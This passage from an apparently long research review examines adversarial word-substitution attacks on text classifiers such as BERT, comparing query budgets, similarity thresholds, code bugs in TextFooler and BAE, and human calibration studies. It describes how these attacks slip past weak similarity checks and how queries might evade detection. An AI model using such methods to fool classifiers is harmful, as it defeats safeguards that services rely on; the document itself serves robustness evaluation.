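| Words in random order | W × T | 53.9% | 118 | 53.4% | 24 |
| Greedy over all words | W² × T | 63.2% | 1,480 | 59.4% | 69 |
| Beam search, 8 versions | 8 × W² × T | 67.3% | 9,674 | 65.8% | 303 |
| Genetic algorithm | g × p × T | 62.1% | 8,257 | 65.6% | 1,063 |
| Particle swarm | g × p × W × T | 74.9% | 28,971 | 65.4% | 2,078 |

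"Greedy over all words" tries every synonym of every word before each replacement, instead of fixing the order of replacements at the start. Beam search does the same but keeps the eight best versions of the text after each round. Particle swarm optimisation keeps a pool of versions and mixes each one with its own best text so far and the best text in the whole pool.

The genetic algorithm again has a higher success rate than TextFooler's method. But on Yelp, greedy search over all words succeeds slightly more often than the genetic algorithm, with less than a fifth of the queries. Of the 15 cases Yoo and colleagues tested, the genetic algorithm had a higher success rate than beam search with eight versions in only one.

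The random order does much better here than in Jin and colleagues' experiment, where it had to stop after changing a fixed share of the words. It also avoids the queries that ranking uses to test the effect of deleting each word. Ranking matters more with synonyms from HowNet, another dictionary, where the ranked attack succeeded on 91.9% of the Yelp reviews and the random one on 72.3%.

The size of a reported reduction in queries also depends on the baseline. *A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack* (Li and Yang, 2022) says that leading attacks usually need hundreds or thousands of queries per adversarial text and that its own method reduces the average by a factor of 3 to 30. Switching from the genetic search to TextFooler's greedy search reduces the number of queries by a larger factor than that.

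### Fixed budgets and budgets that depend on length

A query budget limits every attack to the same number of queries. Liu and colleagues allowed 1,000 queries per text, following the TextHoaxer experiments. This limit is generous for MR, where it allows 50 queries per word of an average review, but fairly tight for IMDB, where it allows fewer than five.

Guo and colleagues instead gave each dataset three budgets, chosen with TextFooler's average in mind.

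| Dataset | TextFooler's average | Smallest budget | Middle budget | Largest budget | Queries per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 110 | 50 | 100 | 150 | 2.5 to 7.5 |
| AG's News | 255 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 2.3 to 7.0 |
| Yelp | 406 | 200 | 400 | 600 | 1.3 to 3.9 |
| IMDB | 733 | 400 | 700 | 1,000 | 1.9 to 4.7 |

These budgets are more even, but they depend on the average text length in a dataset, not each text's length. A 300-word Yelp review gets the same 200 queries as a 50-word one, and TextFooler would run out before it finished ranking the longer review's words. The smallest budgets are only about 40% to 55% of the queries TextFooler normally uses, so its low success rates at those budgets are partly a result of the test's design.

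Any single query budget can favour one kind of attack, so it is better to plot the success rate against the budget. On MR, TextFooler succeeded on 13.7% of the reviews with 50 queries, 51.9% with 100 and 73.2% with 150. A reader who saw only the average of 110 queries might wrongly conclude that a budget of about 110 was enough for nearly every review.

Which attack performs best can also depend on the query budget. Yoo and colleagues compared attacks at budgets of up to 20,000 queries for Yelp and 3,000 for MR. On both datasets, methods that rank the words before replacing any led at small budgets, but greedy search over all words and beam search overtook them at larger ones. At the smallest budgets, replacing words in random order beat ranking them by deletion, because the replacements could start at once.

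Lv and colleagues tested budgets from 30 to 750 queries on MR and from 100 to 2,500 on IMDB and Yelp. Their attack found several times as many adversarial texts as TextFooler at small budgets, but the gap in success rates narrowed as the budget grew, so a test with only 2,500 queries would have missed most of the difference.

In Guo and colleagues' test on MR, the success rate of the label-only attacks barely depended on the query budget, because the attacks used the extra queries to make the texts more similar to the originals. A more useful curve for these attacks would show, for each budget, the share of texts that both change the label and reach a fixed similarity threshold.

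### Why an attacker might have few queries

Researchers justify tight query budgets by citing the price of queries, the limits that services impose and the risk of detection. Guo and colleagues (2026) cite price and add that many similar inputs could expose the attacker, but assume both without measuring either.

How much the price of queries matters depends on the attacker's goal. At a hypothetical $1 per 1,000 queries, TextFooler's 166 queries on an MR review would cost about 17 cents, and its 4,403 queries on a fake news article would cost $4.40. Neither amount would deter someone attacking one valuable text. A researcher comparing several attacks on 1,000 texts, with 1,000 queries per text, would pay $1,000 for each attack.

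Liu and colleagues tested only 100 reviews each on Google and Alibaba because, they write, both provide limited service. They allowed 350 queries, presumably per review, since 350 in total would leave only three or four for each. A limit on speed would be a milder obstacle. At 60 queries a minute, TextFooler would need less than three minutes for an average MR review and about 73 minutes for an average fake news article.

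Detection may be the most serious constraint, because attacks that swap words produce a recognisable series of texts. To rank the words of an average fake news article, TextFooler submits 885 copies of it, each with a different word missing. A service could compare new submissions with recent ones and block an account that sends so many near-duplicates. Lv and colleagues write that such heavy querying "might be easily detected", but neither their experiments nor those of Guo and colleagues include a system to detect it. The number of similar queries that would expose an attacker is therefore unknown, and it would also depend on whether the attacker could spread them over several accounts.

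A query budget is only a rough proxy for the risk of detection, because 50 versions of one review that differ by a word each may be easier to spot than 200 unrelated texts.

Bethany and colleagues' attack and *SEP-Attack*, both from 2026, need at most ten queries per text. TextFooler could not finish ranking the words of a 20-word review with that many.

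## How is similarity computed, and what does a threshold mean?

A similarity threshold of 0.80 can be strict or lenient, depending on which program computes the similarity, what scale it uses and which two texts it compares. For example, Jin and colleagues describe TextFooler's threshold ε as a minimum cosine similarity but don't give a value, and their released code measures something else.

### What each measure misses

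TextFooler compares each replacement word with the original by the cosine similarity of their counter-fitted vectors. Perfect synonyms should have a similarity of 1 and perfect antonyms 0, according to *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021). A minimum similarity of 0.5 should therefore stop "good" from replacing "bad".

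Similarity between word vectors ignores the sentence the words appear in, so a replacement can pass the threshold and still not fit. Jin and colleagues list an error in which TextFooler replaced "shows" with "testify" in "One man shows the ransom money to the other". *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) gives the example of a review that calls a restaurant's service "poor", where a synonym list might offer "broke". A minimum similarity for each word also doesn't limit the total change to the text. If every replacement has a similarity of 0.75, a text with one replacement and a text with twenty both pass a threshold of 0.7.

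A sentence encoder compares whole passages, so in principle it can detect that "testify" doesn't fit, but it has trouble with short texts. Jin and colleagues found that USE's scores became more stable above about ten words, and they considered it less sensitive to changes of meaning in sentences of under 20 words. USE is also less accurate than a version of BERT trained to score similarity. Morris and colleagues cite results from the STS Benchmark, which compares programs' similarity scores with human ratings. The correlation with those ratings was 0.782 for USE and 0.865 for BERT.

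The encoder's score may also measure little more than how many words have changed. Jin and colleagues compared the average similarity with the average share of changed words for each dataset and target model. A linear fit explained 94% of the variation on the classification datasets and 97% on the sentence-pair datasets. They conclude that both measures are useful, but the result could equally mean that one is redundant. However, averages can hide large differences between individual texts.

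An attack can score higher on similarity when it inserts words as well as replacing them. Garg and Ramakrishnan's attack, BAE, uses a BERT language model to find words that fit the context, then inserts them or swaps them for existing words. Against BERT on Amazon reviews, the version that only replaces words produced texts with an average similarity of 0.772. The version that also inserts words averaged 0.830, although human judges found its texts less natural. Garg and Ramakrishnan see this as a shortcoming of USE.

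BERTScore compares two texts word by word, but with vectors that depend on the context, so "shows" has a different vector in each sentence. Moraffah and Liu use this version:

R = Σᵢ wᵢ × maxⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ)

Here uᵢ is the vector of the i-th word of the original text, vⱼ is the vector of the j-th word of the changed text, and wᵢ is the weight of the i-th original word. The formula finds the best match for each original word and adds up the weighted similarities.

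Suppose "The acting is weak" becomes "The acting is strong". If each of the four words has a weight of 1/4, the first three match perfectly, and "weak" and "strong" have a similarity of 0.8, the score is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.8) / 4 = 0.95. These numbers are made up, but *From Insight to Exploit* (2025), a paper on attacks that use several language models together, warns that replacing an adjective with its antonym could deceive a check based on BERTScore, because BERT has a limited ability to recognize antonyms. An added "not" also has no term of its own in the formula, so it can lower the score only by changing the vectors of the words around it.

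The perturbation rate is the share of words changed, and it doesn't measure how much the meaning changes. Changing "weak" to "strong" in a nine-word review gives a rate of 11% and reverses a judgement, while changing "dull" to "flat" and "weak" to "feeble" in the same review gives 22% and keeps both judgements. Edit distance, which counts character changes, has the same weakness. Related measures such as BLEU, which comes from machine translation, count the word sequences that two texts share. Morris and colleagues note that these measures take little compute but agree with human judgement less well than sentence encoders do.

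Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σᵢ log pᵢ)

Perplexity is computed from the probability that a language model gives each word in its context. If every word has a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4, and more predictable wording has a lower perplexity. Perplexity is a check on fluency and does not measure whether two texts agree in meaning. Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) point out in *BERT-ATTACK* that "I like the dog" is just as fluent as "I like the cat".

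A limit on fluency can also be loose. TextAttack includes a faster version of Alzantot and colleagues' genetic attack that allows the log-probability of a six-word passage to differ from the original's by up to 5. If these are natural logarithms, the new wording can be about 148 times less probable than the old.

### Cosine, angle and distance

A threshold can refer to the cosine of the angle between two vectors, to the angle itself or to the distance between the vectors' endpoints. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 1 + 1 − 2 cos θ, so:

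distance = √(2 − 2 cos θ)

angular similarity = 1 − θ/π

The angle θ is in radians, and π radians equal 180 degrees. The vectors (4, 3) and (3, 4) from the earlier example have a cosine similarity of 0.96. The angle between them is 16.3 degrees, or 0.284 radians, so their angular similarity is 0.910. When both vectors are scaled to length 1, the distance between them is 0.283.

| Cosine | Angle in degrees | Angle in radians | Angular similarity | Distance |
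|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.980 | 11.5 | 0.200 | 0.936 | 0.200 |
| 0.936 | 20.6 | 0.359 | 0.886 | 0.357 |
| 0.878 | 28.6 | 0.500 | 0.841 | 0.495 |
| 0.800 | 36.9 | 0.644 | 0.795 | 0.632 |
| 0.500 | 60.0 | 1.047 | 0.667 | 1.000 |
| 0.200 | 78.5 | 1.369 | 0.564 | 1.265 |
| 0 | 90.0 | 1.571 | 0.500 | 1.414 |

Cosine and angular similarity are easy to confuse because they nearly agree around 0.8. At higher similarities, the angular score is lower than the cosine. At low similarities, it is much higher. For example, two texts whose embedding vectors are at a right angle have a cosine similarity of 0 but an angular similarity of 0.5.

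TextAttack uses both cosine and angular similarity. The default threshold in its general sentence-encoder check is a cosine of 0.8, but the default in its USE check is an angular similarity of 0.8, which is equivalent to a cosine of 0.809. For Sentence-BERT, another sentence encoder, the default is a cosine of 0.7. A researcher who reports only "TextAttack's default threshold" therefore hasn't told the reader which threshold was used.

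The sentence-encoder check has a similar problem with its option for Euclidean (straight-line) distance. The code adds up the squared differences but never takes the square root, so a limit of 0.5 allows a true distance of √0.5, or about 0.71. For vectors of length 1, this corresponds to a cosine of 0.75, whereas a true distance of 0.5 corresponds to 0.875.

The same confusion may explain why sources give two different thresholds for Alzantot and colleagues' attack, which limits the distance between word vectors. TextAttack's comments on the faster version give the limit as a Euclidean distance of 0.5, while Morris and colleagues give it as 0.75 on the cosine scale. The two are equivalent if the 0.5 is a squared distance and the vectors have length 1. The name of TextAttack's setting, "max_mse_dist", also suggests a squared distance, since "mse" usually stands for "mean squared error".

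### The missing π in TextFooler

TextAttack calls its versions of published attacks "recipes". The comments in its TextFooler recipe list two differences between the paper and the released code.

Jin and colleagues give 0.7 as the minimum cosine similarity between a word and its replacement, but TextAttack's developers concluded from the code and from tests that the real minimum was 0.5. The lower minimum widens the permitted angle between the two word vectors from 46 to 60 degrees. If the developers are right, Jin and colleagues' published success rates probably reflect the looser limit.

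The other concerns whole sentences. The code measures the angle between the two USE vectors but omits the division by π, so it computes 1 − θ instead of 1 − θ/π. With a threshold of 0.5, the condition becomes:

1 − θ ≥ 0.5, so θ ≤ 0.5 radians (28.6 degrees)

cos θ ≥ cos 0.5 ≈ 0.878

1 − θ/π ≥ 1 − 0.5/π ≈ 0.841

TextAttack therefore uses a threshold of 0.841 on the angular scale, which Hauser and colleagues convert to an equivalent cosine of 0.878. The table shows how much the scale matters for the two thresholds that TextFooler and BAE use.

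| Scale | Widest angle at 0.5 | Equivalent cosine | Widest angle at 0.8 | Equivalent cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 60.0° | 0.500 | 36.9° | 0.800 |
| Angular similarity | 90.0° | 0 | 36.0° | 0.809 |
| 1 − θ, without π | 28.6° | 0.878 | 11.5° | 0.980 |

Mistakenly omitting the division by π made TextFooler's similarity check stricter. With the division, a threshold of 0.5 would have allowed two texts whose embeddings were at a right angle. But using the same 0.5 threshold with cosine similarity allows much less similar texts than the original attack did.

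The formula without π, 1 − θ, can also fall as low as 1 − π, or about −2.14, although Jin and colleagues define Sim as a function with values between 0 and 1. Even a threshold of 0 on this scale requires a cosine of at least 0.540.

Users of the original TextFooler code may not know which similarity formula their copy uses. On GitHub, one user asked the developers whether they had already fixed the threshold problem that TextAttack reported.

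### What happened to BAE's 0.8

Garg and Ramakrishnan state a threshold of 0.8 for the cosine similarity of USE vectors, which would allow an angle of up to 36.9 degrees. But their code builds on TextFooler's and, according to the comments in TextAttack's BAE recipe, also leaves out the π in the angular similarity formula, 1 − θ/π. The condition is then 1 − θ ≥ 0.8, so θ can be at most 0.2 radians, or 11.5 degrees. This corresponds to a cosine similarity of at least 0.980 or an angular similarity of at least 0.936.

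TextAttack's developers made this conversion and got 0.936338. They then set the metric to "cosine", although the number is an angular similarity. As a minimum cosine, 0.936 allows angles up to 20.6 degrees, almost twice the 11.5 degrees allowed in BAE's code. This threshold is still stricter than the 0.8 in the paper.

BAE's sentence threshold is therefore a minimum cosine of 0.800 in the paper, 0.980 in the original code and 0.936 in TextAttack. Hauser and colleagues list it as 0.936, which is correct for the TextAttack version they ran but not for the attack Garg and Ramakrishnan ran.

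### The 15-word window

In TextFooler and BAE, the sentence similarity check compares only the 15-word passages around the word that the attack has just replaced, so in a 215-word film review it leaves out the other 200 words.

A simplified encoder shows what difference this makes. Suppose it averages the vectors of the words, that these all have the same length, and that any two different words are at a right angle. If an attack replaces k of the n words in a text, and no word occurs twice, the cosine similarity is:

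(n − k) / n

Replacing one word gives a similarity of 214/215, or 0.995, in a 215-word review and 14/15, or 0.933, in a 15-word window. The window makes the check more sensitive to a single bad replacement, which might barely change an encoder's output for a long text. With full texts and a threshold of 0.878, an attack on this encoder could replace 26 of the 215 words with completely unrelated ones and still pass the check.

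The drawback is that the check doesn't compare the texts as a whole. An attack can make a few replacements in each passage, keeping every passage close to its counterpart while changing the whole text a good deal. The exact numbers would differ with a real encoder, which gives some words more influence than others.

### Texts shorter than the window

TextAttack's TextFooler and BAE recipes give every text of fewer than 15 words a similarity score of 1, so these texts pass the similarity threshold no matter how the attack has changed them. The limits on replacement words still apply.

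This exemption covers a lot of the data in these experiments. Sentences average eight words in SNLI and 11 in MultiNLI. The film reviews in MR average 20 words, so some are exempt too. The best-known TextFooler example, the review about characters in "impossibly contrived situations", has 12 words, so TextAttack's version of the sentence check would not have tested it.

In an e-mail that TextAttack's developers quote, a BAE author says that BAE's own code lowers the threshold to 0.1 for short texts, which "translates roughly to almost always accepting the new text". That description may not be quite right, because if the code compares 0.1 with 1 − θ, the angle θ can be at most 0.9 radians, so the cosine must be at least 0.62.

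The exemption may explain an odd result in Jin and colleagues' paper. When they removed TextFooler's sentence check, the average similarity of the adversarial texts against BERT fell from 0.65 to 0.58 on MR and from 0.86 to 0.82 on IMDB, but only from 0.45 to 0.44 on SNLI. They suggest that USE is not very sensitive to changes of meaning in short sentences. If their code treated short texts as leniently as TextAttack does, a simpler explanation is that the check had rejected almost nothing on most SNLI sentences.

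### How small steps add up

Like TextFooler's pseudo-code, TextAttack's recipe compares each new version of the text with the previous version instead of the original. BAE's code did the same, according to the e-mail about BAE.

For example, an attack might start with the review "The plot is dull and the acting is weak" and use a threshold of 0.90 (leaving aside the exemption for short texts). If replacing "weak" with "feeble" gives a similarity of 0.93 to the original, the change passes. If then replacing "dull" with "flat" lowers that similarity to 0.87, the definition doesn't allow the change. But the attack still accepts the new version if its similarity to the previous one is 0.94.

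The total drift is bounded because the angle between the first and last versions is at most the sum of the angles between successive versions. If the encoder reads the whole text and each step can turn the vector by up to 0.5 radians, then k steps can turn it by up to 0.5k radians. The cosine similarity between the first and last versions is therefore at least cos(0.5k) for up to six steps. From the seventh step on, 0.5k exceeds π radians (180 degrees), and the similarity can take any value.

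This worst case requires every step to turn the vector in the same direction. Under a milder assumption, each step still turns it by the full 0.5 radians, but in a direction unrelated to the earlier turns. Each step then multiplies the cosine with the original vector by cos 0.5, or 0.878.

| Accepted replacements | Widest possible angle | Lowest possible cosine | Cosine with unrelated directions |
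|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.6° | 0.878 | 0.878 |
| 2 | 57.3° | 0.540 | 0.770 |
| 3 | 85.9° | 0.071 | 0.676 |
| 4 | 114.6° | −0.416 | 0.593 |
| 7 | 180.0° | −1.000 | 0.401 |

The check guarantees little after three replacements and nothing after seven. TextFooler replaced nine or ten words in an average AG's News article to mislead BERT. BAE's steps are smaller, at 0.2 radians each, but five can add up to one radian and lower the cosine to 0.540.

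The 15-word window weakens the guarantee further, because each step may test a different part of the text. With the simplified encoder, the old and new versions of a passage differ in one word out of 15 at every step, so the similarity is always 14/15, or 0.933. An attack could replace every word in the text with an unrelated one and pass a threshold of 0.878 each time. If the check compared each passage with the original instead, a second replacement in the same passage would lower the similarity to 13/15, or 0.867, and fail.

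A single word's meaning can also drift over repeated substitutions. TextFooler avoids this by never changing the same word twice. TextAttack's recipe for an improved genetic algorithm from 2019 may change a word more than once, and it compares each new word with the one it replaces at that step. "Weak" could become "feeble", then "frail", then "elderly", with each pair close enough to pass.

### How much the drift matters in practice

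Hauser and colleagues measured how the choice of reference text affects TextFooler's success rate against BERT. They kept the thresholds the same but compared each new version with the original text. They also ran the attack without the sentence check.

| Sentence check | Success on AG's News | Success on Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.8% | 91.4% |
| Compared with the previous version | 85.0% | 90.5% |
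| Compared with the original | 25.0% | 49.2% |

In its usual form, the check lowers the success rate by only about four percentage points on AG's News and one on Yelp. Comparing with the original text lowers the rate by a further 60 points on AG's News and 41 on Yelp. Most of TextFooler's successes in this experiment therefore depended on drift. The Yelp reviews all had fewer than 80 words, and the result could differ for longer ones.

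The similarities that Jin and colleagues report for their finished texts are consistent with this. Against BERT, the average was 0.57 on AG's News and 0.45 on SNLI. If every text had a cosine of at least 0.878 to its original, the average would also be at least 0.878. Only one of the 15 averages for the classification datasets is above that value, 0.89 for WordCNN on IMDB. If no text had a negative similarity, at most 65% of the AG's News texts against BERT met the threshold.

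Drift could plausibly explain the low average on AG's News, and the exemption for short texts could plausibly explain the one on SNLI. Both are inferences, because Jin and colleagues didn't report how far each text moved at each step.

Another possibility is that the published averages are not cosines. If the same code computed them, they could be values of 1 − θ. An average of 0.57 would then mean an average angle of 0.43 radians, or a cosine of about 0.91, which is consistent with the threshold. SNLI's 0.45 would correspond to a cosine of about 0.85, still slightly below the threshold.

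Garg and Ramakrishnan ran TextFooler against BERT on MR and report an average similarity of 0.902, compared with Jin and colleagues' 0.65. A different scale could explain the gap, but so could a stricter threshold, since Garg and Ramakrishnan may have applied their threshold of 0.8 to TextFooler as well. Hauser and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they compare success rates, so their evidence doesn't depend on the scale of the published averages.

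BAE's published average similarities are also below its stated threshold of 0.8 in several cases. Against BERT, the version that only replaces words averaged 0.772 on Amazon reviews and 0.764 on MPQA, a dataset of opinions. Some texts must therefore have had a cosine similarity below 0.8 to their originals. The window, the lenient treatment of short texts and the comparison with the previous version could each explain this.

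TextAttack's BAE recipe compares each new passage with the original, as the BAE author suggested in the same e-mail. The recipe therefore limits total drift more strictly than BAE's own code does, but limits each single step less strictly. On Yelp, Hauser and colleagues found a success rate of 31.5% for this recipe, while Garg and Ramakrishnan reported that the attack lowered accuracy from 95% to 31%, which implies a success rate of 67%. The two groups used different models and samples, so the reference text is only one possible reason for the gap.

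### Where the thresholds come from

The table compares the thresholds in several papers with those in the code, and gives the reason for each value. Cosine similarities are minimums.

| Attack | Threshold stated | Threshold implemented | Reason for the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzantot and colleagues (2018) | Word-vector distance of at most 0.5, according to TextAttack | Word cosine of 0.75, according to Morris and colleagues; no sentence encoder | None given in TextAttack |
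| TextFooler (2019) | Word cosine of 0.7; no value for ε | Word cosine of 0.5; sentence cosine of 0.878, compared with the previous version | For words, a balance between variety and similarity |
| BAE (2020) | Sentence cosine of 0.8 | 0.980 in the original code, compared with the previous version; 0.936 in TextAttack, compared with the original | Most other settings copied from TextFooler for a fair comparison; none for 0.8 itself |
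| BERT-Attack (2020) | A sentence threshold without a value | 0.4 to 0.7 on IMDB and 0 to 0.2 on MultiNLI in the original tests; 0.2 in TextAttack | A balance between meaning and success rate |
| *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) | Several values | Varied in the experiments | To maintain similarity while using the same prompt on all datasets |
| LBA (2026) | None | Similarity counts for 25% of the quality score | Tests of how sensitive the results were to the weights |

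BERT-Attack also uses BERT to suggest replacement words, and its thresholds are the lowest in the table. Li, Ma and colleagues write that they set a threshold to "balance between semantic preservation and attack success rate", but their paper doesn't give the value. The numbers come from correspondence quoted in TextAttack's *BERT-Attack* recipe. On MultiNLI, the threshold was between 0 and 0.2, so a text could pass even if its embedding was nearly at a right angle to the original's.

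If researchers lower the threshold ε until the attack succeeds often enough, a high success rate partly reflects their choice of threshold. Using a lower threshold for short sentences, where USE gives low scores anyway, also makes the criterion for success differ between datasets.

TextAttack's developers objected to setting a separate threshold for each dataset because, they argue, a real attacker couldn't work out the right one from the training data. They use 0.2 on every dataset, which they consider the fairest value. This makes the datasets easier to compare, but 0.2 is far below the 0.4 to 0.7 that BERT-Attack's developers used for IMDB.

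The TextAttack recipe also checks similarity during the search, whereas the researchers in the original experiments generated all the adversarial texts first and then removed those with low similarity scores. With the recipe, the attack can try another word after a rejection, so it may succeed more often at the same threshold.

Hauser and colleagues' results give an idea of how much the threshold matters. In TextAttack, BAE and BERT-Attack both use BERT to generate about 50 candidates per word, but the minimum cosine similarity between sentence embeddings is 0.936 for BAE and 0.2 for BERT-Attack. BAE succeeded on 14.3% of the AG's News texts and 31.5% of the Yelp texts, compared with 79.4% and 93.5% for BERT-Attack. The threshold isn't the only difference, since BAE also checks parts of speech and compares 15-word passages, while BERT-Attack compares full texts and may change up to 40% of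 the words.

In *From Insight to Exploit*, a language model scores the similarity of the original and adversarial texts, and the attack remained successful at every threshold tested. This could mean that the attack easily finds close paraphrases, or that the model gives almost everything a high score. The paper argues that BERTScore and cosine similarity don't reflect the quality of adversarial texts well, but a language model's score of 0.8 also has no fixed meaning until somebody compares it with readers' judgements.

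## Which thresholds match human judgements of meaning?

Morris and colleagues asked people to rate reworded texts and chose a minimum cosine similarity of 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences. TextFooler's code uses 0.5 and 0.878. With the stricter limits and a grammar check, the attack's success rate against BERT on MR fell from 86.6% to 10.6%. Jin and colleagues had earlier reported that people found TextFooler's texts very close to the originals. The two groups asked their raters different questions, which probably explains much of the disagreement.

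### TextFooler's own human study

Jin and colleagues tested 100 adversarial texts from MR targeting WordLSTM and 100 from SNLI targeting BERT. Two native English speakers with a university-level education completed each task after passing a trial batch.

The judges labelled a shuffled mix of original and adversarial texts. Their labels for the two versions agreed in 92% of cases on MR and 85% on SNLI. They also scored each adversarial text as similar to its original (1), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0). The average scores were 0.91 on MR and 0.86 on SNLI. Grammar ratings, on a scale of 1 to 5, fell only from 4.22 to 4.01 on MR and from 4.50 to 4.27 on SNLI.

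Jin and colleagues conclude that people perceive little difference between the two versions. But an average of 0.91 could mean that, out of every 100 texts, 91 were similar and 9 dissimilar, or that 82 were similar and 18 ambiguous. The result also depends heavily on who the judges were, because each task had only two. Both datasets contain short texts, so the study didn't cover the AG's News articles, where TextFooler replaced 22% of the words to mislead BERT.

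### "Similar" or "the same meaning"?

Morris and colleagues ran TextFooler against BERT on MR, IMDB and Yelp and took 100 successful adversarial texts from each dataset. They collected ten ratings per text on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Workers saw the original and adversarial texts side by side, with the differences highlighted, and rated the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

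The average was 3.28, a little above "not sure". Alzantot and colleagues' genetic attack averaged 2.70, but it targeted an LSTM, so the two averages aren't a fair comparison of the attacks.

On MR alone, TextFooler averaged 3.37 out of 5, or 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is far below the 0.91 that Jin and colleagues report for the same dataset. The comparison is rough because their scale had three options instead of five, but that difference is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

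Morris and colleagues blame the word "similar", because people tend to call two sentences similar when they share most of their words, even if they mean different things. "The acting is weak" and "The acting is strong" share three of their four words, so a judge could reasonably call them similar but say they differ in meaning. Mechanical Turk offers a ready-made form with answers from "Not Similar At All" to "Highly Similar", and this wording favours attacks that replace a few words.

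This explanation is plausible, but Morris and colleagues don't report having people rate the same texts under both wordings. The two studies also used different judges and different target models. Jin and colleagues write that their judges had to decide whether each text "retains the meaning" of the original, so the instructions may have been better than one would guess from the answer options.

Hauser and colleagues found that people can misunderstand even a question about meaning. In their first trial, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning of a sentence. They then added an example and stressed that the question was about meaning, not about whether both words fit the context. They also warn that people comparing two long documents won't look closely at a few changed words, so a study should show them the passages that differ.

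Judges still disagreed a lot on Morris and colleagues' clearer question. On average, 5.09 of the ten chose the most common answer for a text, compared with about 3.8 if all ten had answered at random.

### How Morris and colleagues arrived at 0.9 and 0.98

Morris and colleagues propose that a change preserves meaning if its average rating is at least 4, which stands for "agree". They then looked for thresholds that would produce such ratings:

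1. They showed people pairs of words and asked whether replacing the first with the second generally preserves the meaning of a sentence.
2. They grouped the pairs by cosine similarity, in bins 0.02 wide, and compared the average rating of each bin. From this they chose 0.9 as the word threshold.
3. With the word threshold fixed at 0.9, they generated adversarial texts at sentence thresholds of 0.95, 0.96, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99.
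4. They collected ten ratings for each of 100 texts per threshold, or 5,000 ratings in all. At 0.98, judges on average agreed that the texts preserved the meaning.

The new word threshold reduces the maximum angle allowed between two word vectors from 60 degrees to about 26. For sentence vectors, the maximum falls from 28.6 degrees to 11.5.

Morris and colleagues built these limits into a version of TextFooler called TFAdjusted. It also rejects a replacement if LanguageTool, a free grammar checker, detects a new error. In one film review, TextFooler changed "clever bits" to "clever smithereens", while TFAdjusted chose "clever traits". Both edits switched BERT's label from negative to positive. But in a random sample of ten reviews, TextFooler succeeded on nine and TFAdjusted only on this one.

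| Dataset | Meaning rating, TextFooler | Meaning rating, TFAdjusted | Success, TextFooler | Success, TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| SNLI | not rated | not rated | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MultiNLI | not rated | not rated | 95.1% | 14.8% |

(The same paper gives TextFooler 91.1% on MR in its separate comparison of greedy and genetic search.)

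The ratings rose on all three datasets, but on Yelp the average stayed slightly below the required 4. The Yelp average may also be based on fewer texts. If TFAdjusted attacked 1,000 reviews, a 5.3% success rate would have produced at most 53 texts to rate. No one rated the SNLI and MultiNLI texts, so the study doesn't establish whether the same thresholds suit very short sentences.

### The word threshold matters most

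To find out which limit caused the drop in success, Morris and colleagues removed one constraint from TFAdjusted at a time.

| Constraint removed | MR | IMDB | Yelp | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6% | 13.9% | 5.3% | 7.2% | 14.3% |
| Grammar check | 11.6% | 15.0% | 5.8% | 9.0% | 15.4% |
| Sentence threshold | 28.7% | 45.0% | 22.9% | 31.2% | 44.4% |
| Word threshold | 52.9% | 87.1% | 74.6% | 69.8% | 82.7% |

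Removing the word threshold raised the success rate most on every dataset, while removing the grammar check hardly changed it.

On IMDB, the attack succeeded on 87.1% of the reviews when the word threshold was removed and the sentence threshold stayed at 0.98. The original TextFooler, with its much looser sentence threshold, succeeded on 85.0%. A strict sentence threshold alone therefore did little to stop the attack on these long reviews. Morris and colleagues didn't have people rate the texts produced without the word threshold, so the table measures the effect on success but not on meaning.

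In the calibration of the 0.98 sentence threshold, people only saw texts whose replacement words had already passed the 0.9 word threshold. A researcher who applies 0.98 to an attack with no word threshold therefore can't assume that people would rate the results equally well.

### How much depends on the cut-off and the average?

The required rating of 4 is a choice. If any rating above 3 were enough, meaning that people leaned towards agreement, TextFooler's original texts would pass on all three rated datasets. A spammer might accept that lower threshold, but someone building a test set might want every text to reach 4.5.

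Averages can also hide bad texts. In an extreme case, TFAdjusted's average of 4.18 on MR could include 27 texts out of 100 with an average rating of 2 ("disagree"), if the other 73 were close to 5. Morris and colleagues' rule applies to each changed text, but their calibration uses the average over 100 of them.

Another problem with the sentence threshold is that its ratings cover a range of similarities. Texts generated at a threshold of 0.98 can have any similarity from 0.98 to 1, whereas the word pairs in the bin around 0.9 all have a similarity of about 0.9. If texts at 0.995 averaged 4.4 and texts at 0.98 averaged 3.6, a sample with equal numbers of both would average 4. The threshold would then look right even though the texts that only just pass it fall short. Grouping the ratings by each text's actual similarity would reveal this.

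The word ratings have a different weakness, because people judged the pairs without seeing them in a sentence. The ratings can't be used to detect a mismatch that depends on context, such as replacing "poor" with "broke" in a complaint about service.

### Was the encoder BERT or USE?

Morris and colleagues write in their appendix that they calibrated the sentence threshold with a BERT encoder trained to score similarity, but the description of their code repository gives the result as a USE cosine similarity of 0.98. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) also lists TFAdjusted's threshold as 0.98 with USE.

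The difference matters because the meaning of a cosine of 0.98 depends on the encoder that produced it. Each encoder learns its own mapping from texts to vectors, so one may place nearly all lightly edited texts within a few degrees of the original while another spreads them out. The table gives made-up scores for two changes to "The plot is dull and the acting is weak".

| Change | Encoder A | Encoder B |
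|---|---|---|
| "dull" to "flat" | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| "dull" to "lively" | 0.96 | 0.85 |

Both encoders correctly give "flat" a higher similarity score than the other substitute. With encoder A, a threshold of 0.98 accepts "flat" and rejects the other substitute, but the same threshold rejects both with encoder B. Lowering it to 0.90 separates the two with B but accepts both with A.

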